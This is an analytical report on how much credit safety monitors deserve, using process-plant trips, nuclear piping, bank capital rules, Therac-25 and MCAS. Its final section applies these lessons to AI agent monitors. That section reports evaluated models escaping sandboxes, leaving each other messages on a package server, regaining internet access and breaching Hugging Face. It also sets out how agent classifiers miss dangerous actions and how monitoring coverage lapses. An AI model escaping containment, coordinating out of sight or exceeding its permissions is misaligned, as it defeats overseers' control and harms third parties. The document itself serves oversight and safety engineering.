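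There was also downtime that people knew about. Staff knew in early April 2004 that Tank 912's previous switch wasn't working, but they kept using the tank, which didn't get a new switch until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months. Nine months without protection, averaged over ten years, adds 0.075 to the PFD, more than eight times the 0.0088 that hidden faults add for the fuel valve.

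The gauge and the switch worked on different principles, so someone calculating from the hardware alone might well have treated them as independent, but both depended on how the site was managed. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and neither the site's managers nor the contractor found out why. HSE's *Buncefield response* records convictions against five companies, with almost £10 million in fines and costs.

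### When demands come too often

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD works for the boiling vessel because someone shuts its outlet by mistake only about once in ten years. With 50 demands a year, a fault in the valve will lead to an accident within a week or so, usually long before the yearly test. If someone then repairs the valve, each fault causes only one accident, so the accident rate is simply the valve's fault rate, λ. At two faults per million hours, that is about one accident in 57 years, and testing once a year hardly changes it. The multiplication would predict an accident roughly every two years, which would be right only if each fault remained unrepaired until the yearly test.

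Engineers therefore measure such protections by dangerous failures per hour, a metric that NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics* covers alongside the PFD and the rate of spurious trips. The IEC's standards use different SIL bands above and below one demand a year. The fuel valve with yearly tests meets SIL 2 when demands are rare, but its rate of two dangerous failures per million hours meets only SIL 1 when demands are frequent.

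A protection can move from one mode to the other without anyone redesigning it. At Buncefield, supervisors had come to rely on the gauge's alarms to tell them when to stop filling. Each time the gauge stuck during a delivery, the switch might have been the only protection left. The gauge stuck 14 times between the end of August and mid-December, a rate of about 50 times a year, so a switch meant for rare emergencies was close to being part of routine operation.

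### Voting: missed events against false alarms

Lowering the set point on a pressure trip reduces missed events but causes more spurious trips. With several sensors, the designer can also choose how many must read above the set point before the controller trips.

*Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) gives a general formula for the PFD of such arrangements. If either of two sensors can trip the plant, the PFD is (λτ)²/3, as before. If both must agree, it is λτ, twice that of a single sensor, because a failure in either one now blocks the trip. If two of three must agree, it is (λτ)².

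The table below assumes the same λ and yearly tests for each sensor, and leaves out the rest of the chain. It also assumes that each sensor gives a false alarm once in ten years on average, which staff clear within a day. Where sensors share faults, 10% of the faults that cause missed events are shared, as are 10% of those that cause false alarms.

| Sensors that must agree | PFD if independent | PFD with 10% shared faults | Spurious trips with 10% shared faults |
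|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | One in 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | One in 5 years |
| Both of two | 0.0175 | 0.0166 | One in 100 years |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0011 | One in 100 years |

If the sensors are independent, two-of-three voting misses three times as many events as letting either of two sensors trip the plant. Once they share faults, the two arrangements miss almost the same number of events, and two-of-three voting causes about a twentieth as many spurious trips. This is a good reason to add the third sensor, particularly where operators would otherwise start bypassing the trip. While technicians repair one of the three sensors, the controller can let either of the remaining two trip the plant. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that this is less likely to miss an event than the original vote. It also causes more spurious trips until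 the repair is finished.

Voting catches only errors that make the sensors disagree. Three pressure sensors on one blocked pipe will all read normal, so voting won't catch the fault. Better voting also doesn't make the fuel valve more reliable, and the valve already accounted for most of the chain's probability of failure.

### From failure probability to load on a flare

In the earlier example, ten distillation columns share a flare, and each has a trip with a PFD of 0.01. If a column whose trip fails in a power cut sends the flare 100 tonnes of vapour an hour, the average load across power cuts is ten tonnes an hour. That average is no use for sizing the flare, because about nine power cuts in ten would send it no vapour and about one in ten would send it at least 100 tonnes an hour.

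The designer needs the chance that several trips fail together. If they fail independently, the probability that exactly *k* of the ten fail is:

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trips out of ten. There are 120 ways to choose three, so the probability that exactly three fail is 120 × 0.000001 × 0.932, or 0.000112. Including four or more failures raises this to 0.000114. A flare with room for two columns is therefore too small in about one power cut in 9,000.

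If 5% of each trip's failures come from a cause that disables all ten trips, that cause alone will disable them all in 0.05 × 0.01 of power cuts, or one in 2,000.

| Flare capacity, tonnes an hour | Too small if trips are independent | Too small with a 5% common-cause share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 power cut in 230 | 1 in 230 |
| 200 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 300 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
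| 1,000 | Never, from failed trips | Never, from failed trips |

Increasing the flare's capacity from 200 to 300 tonnes greatly improves the figure in the middle column but barely changes the one in the right-hand column. Any size up to 900 tonnes has almost the same right-hand figure, because a fault that stops all the trips sends the full 1,000 tonnes to the flare. Real shared faults may disable only some of the trips. If one disabled four, for example, some of the extra capacity would help, but four failures would still overload a flare built for two.

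The result is also very sensitive to the PFD. With a PFD of 0.1 for each trip, which Williams and Donovan used in their sample calculation, three or more of ten independent trips would fail in 7% of power cuts. This tenfold increase in the PFD would make the flare about 600 times more likely to be overloaded.

Goyal and Al-Ansari applied the same formula to trips that fail once in twenty demands, to see how the risk changes as a refinery grows. With five trips on a flare, two or more fail in about 2% of emergencies. With thirty, two or more fail in about 45%, so a designer who assumes that only the largest load reaches the flare will be wrong in almost half of emergencies. To reduce the risk to one in 100,000, they would assume six failures among ten trips and ten among thirty. These figures all assume that trips fail independently.

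The number of years between flare overloads depends on how often the power fails. With a power cut every two years, a flare sized for 200 tonnes would be too small about once in 18,000 years if the trips were independent, which meets the target of once in 10,000 years that Williams and Donovan proposed. With the 5% share, it would be too small about once in 3,300 years and miss the target. Enlarging it to 300 tonnes would lengthen the interval only to about 4,000 years.

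## What a monitor must prove before the backstop may be made weaker

A calculated PFD shows how often a trip will fail, but not whether the plant may have a smaller relief valve because the trip exists. Process engineers, nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have all written rules for this kind of decision. The rules differ in what counts as proof and in how much of the backstop an owner may give up.

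### When a trip may replace a relief valve

In 1996, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued the first common rules for using instruments in place of some relief valves. Refineries were already doing this, each in its own way. Henry's *Overpressure by Design* traces the rules from then to their present place in Part 13 of Section XIII of the ASME code.

The code allows a relief valve to be made smaller or left out in two cases. The first is for vessels whose pressure limits itself. If the pump feeding a vessel can't exceed the vessel's rated pressure even against a closed outlet, and nothing else can raise the pressure, the vessel needs neither a relief valve nor a monitor. The second is for vessels whose pressure could rise too far. Instruments may allow a smaller relief valve or none, but they must keep the pressure in every credible event within 116% of the maximum allowable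 working pressure, corrected for temperature. For a vessel rated at 10 bar, that is 11.6 bar. The 1996 rules did not allow the pressure to exceed the maximum.

Saving money alone is not supposed to justify the second route. In the passage Henry quotes, API's *Pressure-Relieving And Depressuring Systems* (2020), the current edition of API 521, accepts reliance on instruments where a relief device is "impractical". Henry, who for 27 years has chaired API's task force on a companion standard, reads this as a rare exception. API's examples include runaway reactions and fluids that would plug a valve, but also reducing the number or size of relief vents. Many owners want that reduction anyway, so a lenient reviewer could approve almost anything.

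The Abu Dhabi National Oil Company's *Flare & Blowdown Philosophy* tells designers to consider trips at the plant inlet on both new and existing sites, because trips allow a smaller flare, which saves a lot of capital. Henry would keep this practice rare. The trips must meet at least SIL 3, which is stricter than at the refinery Prophet and colleagues worked on, where the twelve trips ranged from SIL 1 to SIL 3. The high level makes sense at an inlet because one trip there may be all that keeps the plant's entire incoming flow from reaching the flare.

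### How reliable the trip has to be

Designers usually find the required SIL by layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. They start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the PFD of each protection that could stop it. In Jahanian's simplified form, with one initiating event:

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here f₀ is the frequency of the initiating event, each p is the PFD of one layer, and f is the frequency of the harm. If f is higher than the owner can tolerate, the next layer's PFD must be low enough to bring f down to a tolerable level.

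Suppose someone shuts the boiling vessel's outlet by mistake once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate a burst once in 100,000 years. For a first estimate, a table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives a relief valve a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 and an ordinary control system a PFD of 0.1. An operator's response to an alarm sent through the control system can be assigned a PFD of 0.1 at best.

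| Other layers that earn credit | PFD the trip must achieve |
|---|---|
| Relief valve and operator alarm | 0.1 |
| Relief valve only | 0.01 |
| Operator alarm only | 0.001 |
| None | 0.0001 |

The alarm gets no credit for reducing risk here, because the vessel bursts within four minutes and the pressure takes two and a half of those to reach the trip's set point, which leaves an operator hardly any time to act. Without a relief valve, the trip would need a PFD of 0.0001, at the strict end of SIL 3. The chain of sensor, controller and fuel valve in the earlier calculation achieved only 0.0133. At that PFD, the vessel would burst about once in 75,000 years with the relief valve in place, which just misses the target, and about once in 750 years without it.

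Henry reports that for most systems of this kind API expects the analysis to call for SIL 2 or SIL 3, but the required level depends heavily on how much harm the owner is trying to prevent. Suppose a failed trip would let a vessel reach 120% of its allowable pressure, which would probably do no damage. Under a strict reading of the 1996 rules, any event above the allowable pressure is credible if it happens more than once in 10,000 years. Prophet and colleagues would accept the 120% event once in 100 years and keep the limit of once in 100,000 years for pressures two to three times the allowable value. With a demand every ten years, the strict reading requires a trip PFD of 0.001 and the lenient one 0.1. Grading the limits by consequence seems more sensible, provided the owner fixes them before seeing what each trip would cost.

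LOPA is easy to do badly. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after the Buncefield explosion, lists the errors HSE found in early studies of tank overfilling. Analysts had been too optimistic about human error, counted the same operators twice as protection, ignored common-cause failures and used data unsupported by the site's own experience. The guidance adds that the analyst must sum the results for all initiating events before comparing them with the target; ten events that each just meet the target would add up to ten times the target.

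### Independence, and the limit of ten

LOPA requires the layers to be independent of the initiating event as well as of each other. Most arguments about this concern the basic process control system, the ordinary computer that keeps a plant running. Its faults start many emergencies, but it's also the obvious place to add alarms and shutoffs because the sensors and wiring are already there.

IEC 61511 limits how much risk reduction can be credited to protections in the control system. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who has contributed to the US committee on the standard since 1994, explains the rules in a podcast recorded in January 2025. Such a protection can be credited with a risk reduction factor of at most 10, even if its failure record looks better. The control system can also play at most two parts in any one accident scenario, so it can supply two protections, or only one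 if it also starts the event.

Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and may burst. The control system can turn the burners down to a minimum flame, and it can also sound an alarm when the tubes get hot. Both protections may be counted if a pump failure stops the flow, but only one may be counted if the flow controller itself fails. That one will probably have to be the alarm, because the automatic turndown relies on the same flow sensor as the failed controller.

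Two protections in one control system can still count for a combined risk reduction factor of 100 if they share only the central processor and have separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves. Marszal's fault tree calculations, which account for shared parts, support a factor of 100 but not 1,000. A standby controller doesn't help, because it takes over only after something has detected a fault in the first controller.

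The standard also limits how low a rate of dangerous failures anyone may claim for an ordinary control system. According to Kenexis, the claimed rate can't go below one in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. Counting the one protection such a system may supply brings this to about once in 114 years. If accidents must be rarer than that, the further reduction has to come from equipment outside the control system.

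According to the British guidance, some companies are stricter still and give the control system no credit if it started the event, because independence is so hard to demonstrate. This is probably a good default for new kinds of monitor too. It may leave some real protection uncounted, but it avoids a calculation that few people could check.

### Response time, tests, bypasses and approval

The British guidance applies the condition on response time to gas detectors around fuel tanks. A detector that finds petrol vapour is only part of a protection layer. A person or an automatic system must also stop the overflow before the vapour reaches a flame. This must be done without sending anyone into the cloud to close a valve, and without using a valve or pump whose failure caused the overflow.

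The response also has to suit the event. Goyal and Al-Ansari point out that some shutdown systems protect a furnace from exploding, and respond to conditions inside it that may have nothing to do with pressure in the column it heats. Others leave a small flame burning. Both kinds can work as intended and still leave gas flowing to the flare.

API 521, as Henry quotes it, requires that proof tests actually be run at the interval the designer assumed in the calculation. API also asks whether the site has the skills and staff to maintain the system, which a designer working for a distant contractor may not know.

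Bypasses need the same attention. Marszal warns against using a single switch to bypass several devices, because forgetting to switch it back leaves them all disabled, which is a common-cause failure. Goyal and Al-Ansari would give no credit to a trip that operators are likely to bypass, whatever its calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD).

Finally, someone has to accept responsibility. Under the ASME code, the decision belongs to the vessel's user, not its manufacturer or the design contractor. A team that includes operating staff analyses the possible causes of overpressure, and the person in charge of running the vessel signs the results. Local authorities may also have to agree. Henry studied the pulp industry's digesters, vessels that cook wood chips under pressure. Their relief valves are not always large enough for every event, and instruments are expected to cover the rest,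 so he recommends auditing each digester. In *Vessel Overpressure Protection Using System Design*, Henry expects trips of this kind to become more common as users grow comfortable with them. The audits will then matter more, because users will routinely apply a rule that reviewers wrote for rare cases.

### Nuclear pipes that leak before they break

Nuclear designers traditionally assumed that a large coolant pipe could break completely and suddenly. The escaping water would whip the broken ends around, so designers surrounded the pipes with heavy steel restraints. But tough steel pipes usually crack slowly, and a crack that goes through the wall leaks. If operators can reliably find the leak and shut down the reactor long before the pipe breaks, the restraints may be unnecessary.

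The NRC accepted this argument, known as leak-before-break, for some pipes in 1986 and for more in 1987. Its General Design Criterion 4 now lets owners disregard the mechanical effects of a rupture, such as whipping pipes and jets of water, if analysis shows that a rupture is extremely unlikely. Section 3.6.3 of the NRC's Standard Review Plan sets out the method.

1. Take the smallest leak that the plant can reliably detect, commonly one US gallon a minute, and multiply it by ten.
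2. Calculate how long a crack would have to be to leak that much in normal operation.
3. Calculate how long a crack would have to be to break the pipe under normal loads plus the design earthquake. It must be at least twice as long as the first.
4. Show that the first crack would remain stable even with those loads increased by a factor of 1.4. The plan lets the analyst drop this last margin if the loads are combined in a more conservative way.

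For example, if a 12-centimetre crack would leak ten gallons a minute, the pipe must survive a 24-centimetre crack. The tenfold margin on the leak is by far the largest. Its size is justified because real cracks are rough and crooked, and deposits can partly block them, so they may leak far less than the calculation predicts.

The NRC entirely excludes pipes prone to water hammer, a violent pressure surge that could break a pipe with no warning leak. It also excludes pipes susceptible to corrosion cracking, creep, erosion or fatigue that could undermine the analysis. Numerical margins can't replace these exclusions, because a factor of ten on the leak rate is useless if the pipe breaks without leaking first.

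Even where the leak-before-break argument succeeds, it removes only the protection against mechanical effects. The rule left the containment building and the emergency cooling system sized for a complete break of the largest pipe. The Commission knew this was inconsistent, since it treated the same break as too unlikely for one part of the plant but still assumed it for another. The inconsistency is reasonable because, if the leak-before-break analysis is wrong, a whipping pipe may do a lot of damage nearby, but the plant can still cool the fuel and contain the steam. The restraints also got in the way of inspectors looking for cracks, and working around them exposed staff to more radiation.

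In October 2000, workers at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina found boric acid crusted around a main coolant pipe, the first kind of piping that the NRC had accepted for leak-before-break. Stress corrosion, one of the mechanisms that such an approval requires to be ruled out, had cracked through a weld made of an alloy that designers had expected to resist it. The pipe leaked before it broke, as the theory predicted, but workers found the leak only through a visual inspection during a refuelling shutdown. The NRC largely let existing approvals stand while owners inspected and reinforced similar welds. An approval that depends on ruling out certain mechanisms needs to be reviewed whenever one of them occurs.

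### Bank capital and the model's score

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders lose before its depositors and other creditors do. Supervisors let some banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need to cover trading losses. Lower risk estimates save a bank money, so it has a motive to prefer models that produce them. *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), an international standard from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, ties how much a bank may rely on its model to the model's recent record.

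Each day the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. An exception is a day when the loss is larger. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should have two or three. The Committee takes the model's capital figure, averaged over the previous 60 days, and applies this multiplier:

| Exceptions in 250 trading days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
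| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

Even with a perfect record, a bank must hold 1.5 times the capital its model calculates. Supervisors can require more if they find other weaknesses. A day with missing data normally counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by failing to measure. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch from the model to the Committee's standard formula.

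One year of results is weak evidence, though. An accurate model will have five or more exceptions in about 11% of years, and a model that misses twice as often as it should will still be in the green zone in about 44% of years. These figures also assume that exceptions are independent, but they cluster in crises, so a bad model can have no exceptions until a crisis comes and the bank needs the capital.

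The output floor covers part of this weakness because it doesn't depend on the model's record. Banks measure their overall exposure as risk-weighted assets, in which riskier holdings count for more. Under the Basel rules, the total a bank uses to set its capital can't fall below 72.5% of the total from the standard formulas. If the formulas give £100 billion and the bank's models give £60 billion, the bank must hold capital against £72.5 billion. Lowering the models' total to £50 billion wouldn't reduce the requirement further. The floor applies to the whole bank, however, so models can cut one portfolio's total by more than 27.5% if they cut others by less. Countries are still phasing it in, and the European Union doesn't reach the full 72.5% until 2030.

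Withdrawing credit from a model is hard in practice because models tend to fail when everyone is under pressure. When markets fell in March 2020, exceptions piled up and multipliers were about to rise, so the European Central Bank and the Bank of England gave banks temporary relief. They had some reason to, since higher requirements might have forced banks to sell into a falling market, and the losses reflected extraordinary turbulence as well as poor models. But a penalty that supervisors waive in a crisis gives less protection than the table indicates. A floor is easier to defend because it is in force before the crisis begins.

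### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-rays required a far stronger electron beam, which had to hit a metal target before it reached the patient. If the machine fired the strong beam with the target out of the way, the patient received a massive overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

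*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software missed part of the change because it was still setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.

The Therac-25 did not meet the condition of independence because the software that set up the beam also did the checking, so a single fault could cause the danger and disable the protection. The Therac-20's good record had hidden this problem. Leveson and Turner report that its software contained a similar fault, but its interlocks stopped the beam and the only result was a blown fuse. The manufacturer credited the software alone for a record that also depended on the interlocks.

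The reliability claim had no evidence behind it either. A 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, but it excluded programming errors. If that figure was per treatment, demonstrating it with 95% confidence would have required about 750 million treatments without a failure. The machine also stopped with obscure error messages so often that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, in effect routinely bypassing the stop. After the accidents, the manufacturer added, among other changes, an independent hardware circuit that could shut off the beam.

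### MCAS: more authority on the same sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It acted when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time and required a second type of sensor to confirm that the aircraft was in a tight manoeuvre. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it needed more force, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the requirement for the second type of sensor, so one faulty angle sensor was enough to activate the system. The aircraft carried two angle sensors, but MCAS read only one on any flight.

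On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, the automated flight-control software that relied on that sensor, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

MCAS broke three of the conditions. It lacked independence, because the faulty sensor started the event and nothing could overrule it automatically. It failed on response time, because Boeing counted on pilots to recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final report on the aircraft (2020) that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. It also failed on approval, because key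 certification engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration hadn't known about the increase in MCAS's authority, according to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general.

The 0.6-degree limit had been a backstop that needed no signal, much like a compute cap. It restricted the damage from a bad reading even if nobody noticed the error. Raising it would have been defensible if Boeing had made the trigger more reliable at the same time, but the trigger became less reliable. The limit also applied to each activation rather than to the total, and MCAS could act again soon after the pilots had corrected it. Two uncorrected activations could take the stabiliser close to the end of its travel. The redesigned version compares both sensors, switches itself off if they disagree, and acts only once per event. Pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

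### A checklist for credit

Before relying on a monitor, the designer should decide what to do if it later loses its credit. A bank can raise more capital or sell assets, although neither is easy in a crisis. A plant can't quickly enlarge a relief valve, so it must be able to reduce its load or shut down. If a system can neither strengthen its backstop nor reduce the load on it, the safe amount of credit is close to zero, because the credit can't be withdrawn.

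| Condition | Grant credit only if | Limit or withdraw it when |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A full-strength backstop is impractical or causes harm of its own | A full-strength backstop becomes practical |
| Reliability | Failure records or realistic trials support the claimed PFD | The monitor lacks a formal safety design (allow a factor of 10 at most), or it misses more events than the claim predicts |
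| Independence from the cause | No fault that starts the event can also disable the monitor or trip | Someone finds a shared part; drop the credit for that event |
| Independence from other layers | Each layer has its own sensors, outputs and final devices | Two layers share a control system; allow a combined factor of 100 at most |
| Response time | The complete response, measured with a margin, beats the time to harm | Any part of the response slows down, or the event speeds up |
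| Coverage | The monitor detects this kind of event, and the trip stops it | An event or failure mechanism appears that the analysis excluded |
| Proof tests | The site can run the tests that the calculation assumes | A test is overdue or turns out to miss important faults |
| Bypasses | Each one has an owner, a time limit and a substitute protection | A bypass is active, or operators use it routinely |
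| Approval | The person in charge signs a record that an outsider can follow | Anyone changes the system, its load or its authority; repeat the analysis |
| Floor | The remaining backstop can still prevent the worst outcome alone | A proposal would go below the floor; refuse it, however good the monitor's record |

The bypass row needs a rule that applies on the same day, as the flare shared by ten distillation columns shows. The flare has room for gas from two columns, and with ten independent trips in service it is overloaded in about one power cut in 9,000. If technicians bypass one trip for repair, that column will certainly send its gas to the flare in a power cut, so two failures among the other nine are enough to overload the flare. The chance of an overload rises to about one in 290. Shutting the column down until the repair is finished lowers it to about one in 12,000.

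## How reliable AI monitors are and what credit they can claim

Even a plant's ordinary control system can be credited with a risk reduction factor of only 10, and monitors for AI agents have a much shorter record. The public evidence about these monitors dates mostly from 2026 and comes mainly from one serious incident at OpenAI and from tests of a monitor that Anthropic builds into a coding tool.

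### How a developer watches its agents

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that works in stages. Activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity, run at every token the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators use more computation to examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff on the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI has set 30-minute targets for the alert and for the staff's decision, and the staff should pause the work unless they can show that the alarm is false. This system therefore relies on people to respond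 to the alarm, whereas the boiling vessel's trip relies on electronics.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run the models being monitored. Agents that occupy 1,000 processors would need roughly 200 more for their monitors, although the overhead varies a lot between workloads. The extra compute always gives operators a reason not to monitor work that looks harmless.

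An event can get past such a system in four ways. The monitor may not be running on that workload, or it may run but not flag the event. People may see a flag and let the work continue, or someone may order a stop that doesn't take effect. Published detection rates usually measure only how often a running monitor raises a flag, so they leave out most of what went wrong in the OpenAI incident.

### Work that no monitor covered

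In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security holes in software. The models were supposed to stay in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. They got out through flaws in a server that supplied them with software packages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

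OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they covered many of the company's largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations, in which highly capable models were trying to break into software. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. This made the evaluations one of the least protected places in the company. A backstop should be judged against the share of dangerous events that the monitor covers, not the share of sessions. OpenAI's coverage might have looked good by session count, since coding sessions are numerous, even though the evaluations created both the danger and the gap in monitoring.

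OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is probably true, but it is weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour before reviewing the records. Paging the security team also doesn't stop the models by itself.

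Coverage can also depend on small technical choices by customers. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes what happens to requests that outside software sends to covered models through either of two interfaces, the Responses API or the Chat Completions API.

| Type of request | Can the monitor raise an alert? | Can it stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, using one of three listed ways to carry context between requests | Yes | Yes |
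| Responses API, using none of them | Yes, if the customer has set up alerts | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

The system can block a conversation only if it recognises the next request as part of that conversation, which is presumably why it matters how context is carried. Other safety checks still apply to Chat Completions requests. But a programmer who chooses an interface for convenience may remove the trip without knowing it existed, and turning on alerts doesn't restore it. In the second row of the table, the monitor is only an alarm, and it can be credited only if someone on the customer's side is ready to act on it.

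### Flags that people saw

There were warnings before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's technical report on it shows that agents had been leaving each other messages on the package server since May. In late May an internal team saw an agent doing this and other agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a cybersecurity tool raised an alarm about port sweeps, in which a program tries one network connection after another to see what responds. Responders traced them to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

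Heavy use by the agents took the server down on 4 July. The security team found that someone or something had gained administrator access. The team rebuilt the server and closed the holes it knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. A day later the agents had regained internet access by another route. The OpenAI leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand what the message board meant.

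27 June would count as a success in a test of the monitor alone. But it was a failure of protection, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and no improvement to the detector would have changed that. Even in an industrial plant, an operator's response to an alarm is credited with a PFD of 0.1 at best. OpenAI's new rule should help because staff now have to justify letting a run continue, whereas in June somebody had to justify stopping it.

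### Stops that do not stop everything

OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs after another alarm on 19 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models that had driven the attack. They later found one more version of the model, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Nobody has suggested that it did any harm in those six days, but shutting down nearly every copy may not be enough if one remaining copy can carry on the work.

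Customers can misread the alerts in a similar way. Each alert has a field showing whether the system has paused the request, but OpenAI warns that "true" confirms only that the system registered a block. The agent may still be running, and because the monitor runs alongside the agent rather than ahead of it, the harmful action may already be complete. The automatic shutdown that failed in September 2026 is a similar case.

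The four kinds of miss combine as in any other trip, where every part has to work and the success rates multiply. As an invented example, suppose the monitor covers 95% of dangerous events and flags 90% of those, staff act in time on 90% of the flags, and 98% of the stops take effect. The whole chain then works on 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.98 of demands, or about 75%, which gives a PFD of about 0.25. Flagging every covered event would lower the PFD only to 0.16. Each percentage would look respectable on its own, but both PFDs are worse than SIL 1 allows.

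### What the published tests measured

The most detailed error rates are for Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's models write software and run commands. In its auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, checks each action in place of the user. Anthropic built the classifier to catch agents that do more than the user intended. For example, agents have deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction and tried to restructure a production database.

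gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's results from three sets of data. On 10,000 tool calls from real use, the classifier raised false alarms on 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out without permission.

Anthropic later compared the classifier with human testers. Hyrax reports that the testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 937. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In August 2026, Anthropic switched most of its subscription plans to the classifier, as its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced. On these figures the switch was reasonable, because the people the classifier replaced were catching so few dangerous commands.

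A stress test of the same mode, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, had very different results. The testers wrote 128 scenarios around four routine jobs, such as cleaning up old branches and restarting a service, and varied how specific the instructions were, how much damage a mistake could do and how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions, of which 142 should have been blocked. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through.

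| Test of auto mode | False alarms | Misses | Risk reduction factor if the miss rate were a PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from real use | 0.4% | Not measured | None |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Not measured | 17% | 6 |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Not measured | 5.7% | 18 |
| 1,053 dangerous commands | Not reported | 11% | 9 |
| The same commands, checked by human testers | Not reported | 86% | 1.2 |
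| 253 actions in the stress test | 19.8% | 81% | 1.2 |

Coverage explains part of the gap between 81% and the other figures. Auto mode has several tiers, and only 160 of the 253 actions reached the third, which seems to be the classifier. BestHub's percentages imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never got that far. But the classifier missed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions that did reach it, or 70%. The testers deliberately made the instructions vague in places, so that it was hard to tell what the user had authorised. That makes the test harsher than ordinary use, though not obviously harsher than the situations in which an agent does real damage.

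The 17% miss rate rests on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. At 30%, the factor would fall from 6 to about 3.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something harmful. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and it notes that the model did not always repeat its original behaviour in the replay. OpenAI also tested a reviewing model, similar to Anthropic's classifier, on sessions from the Hugging Face incident. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested.

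### Ten million sessions

False alarms matter more for AI agents than for pressure trips because agents run so many sessions. SecurityBrief reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. If a monitor raised false alarms on 0.1% of ten million sessions, it would produce 10,000 false alerts. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours, or about six people working full-time for the five months.

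Suppose that one session in a million is dangerous and that the monitor catches 90% of those. Reviewers will then receive nine genuine alerts among the 10,000 false ones, or one in about 1,100. Goyal and Al-Ansari expected refinery operators to bypass a trip when ten out of eleven alarms were false. Reviewers in this example would see far more false alarms for each real one, and they would probably read later alerts less carefully than the first.

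Anthropic's 0.4% false alarm rate is per tool call, so the rate per session can be much higher. If a session contains 50 calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or 18%. Ten million such sessions would include 1.8 million with a false alarm. That is tolerable if an alarm only blocks one command, but unworkable if every alarm pages an engineer.

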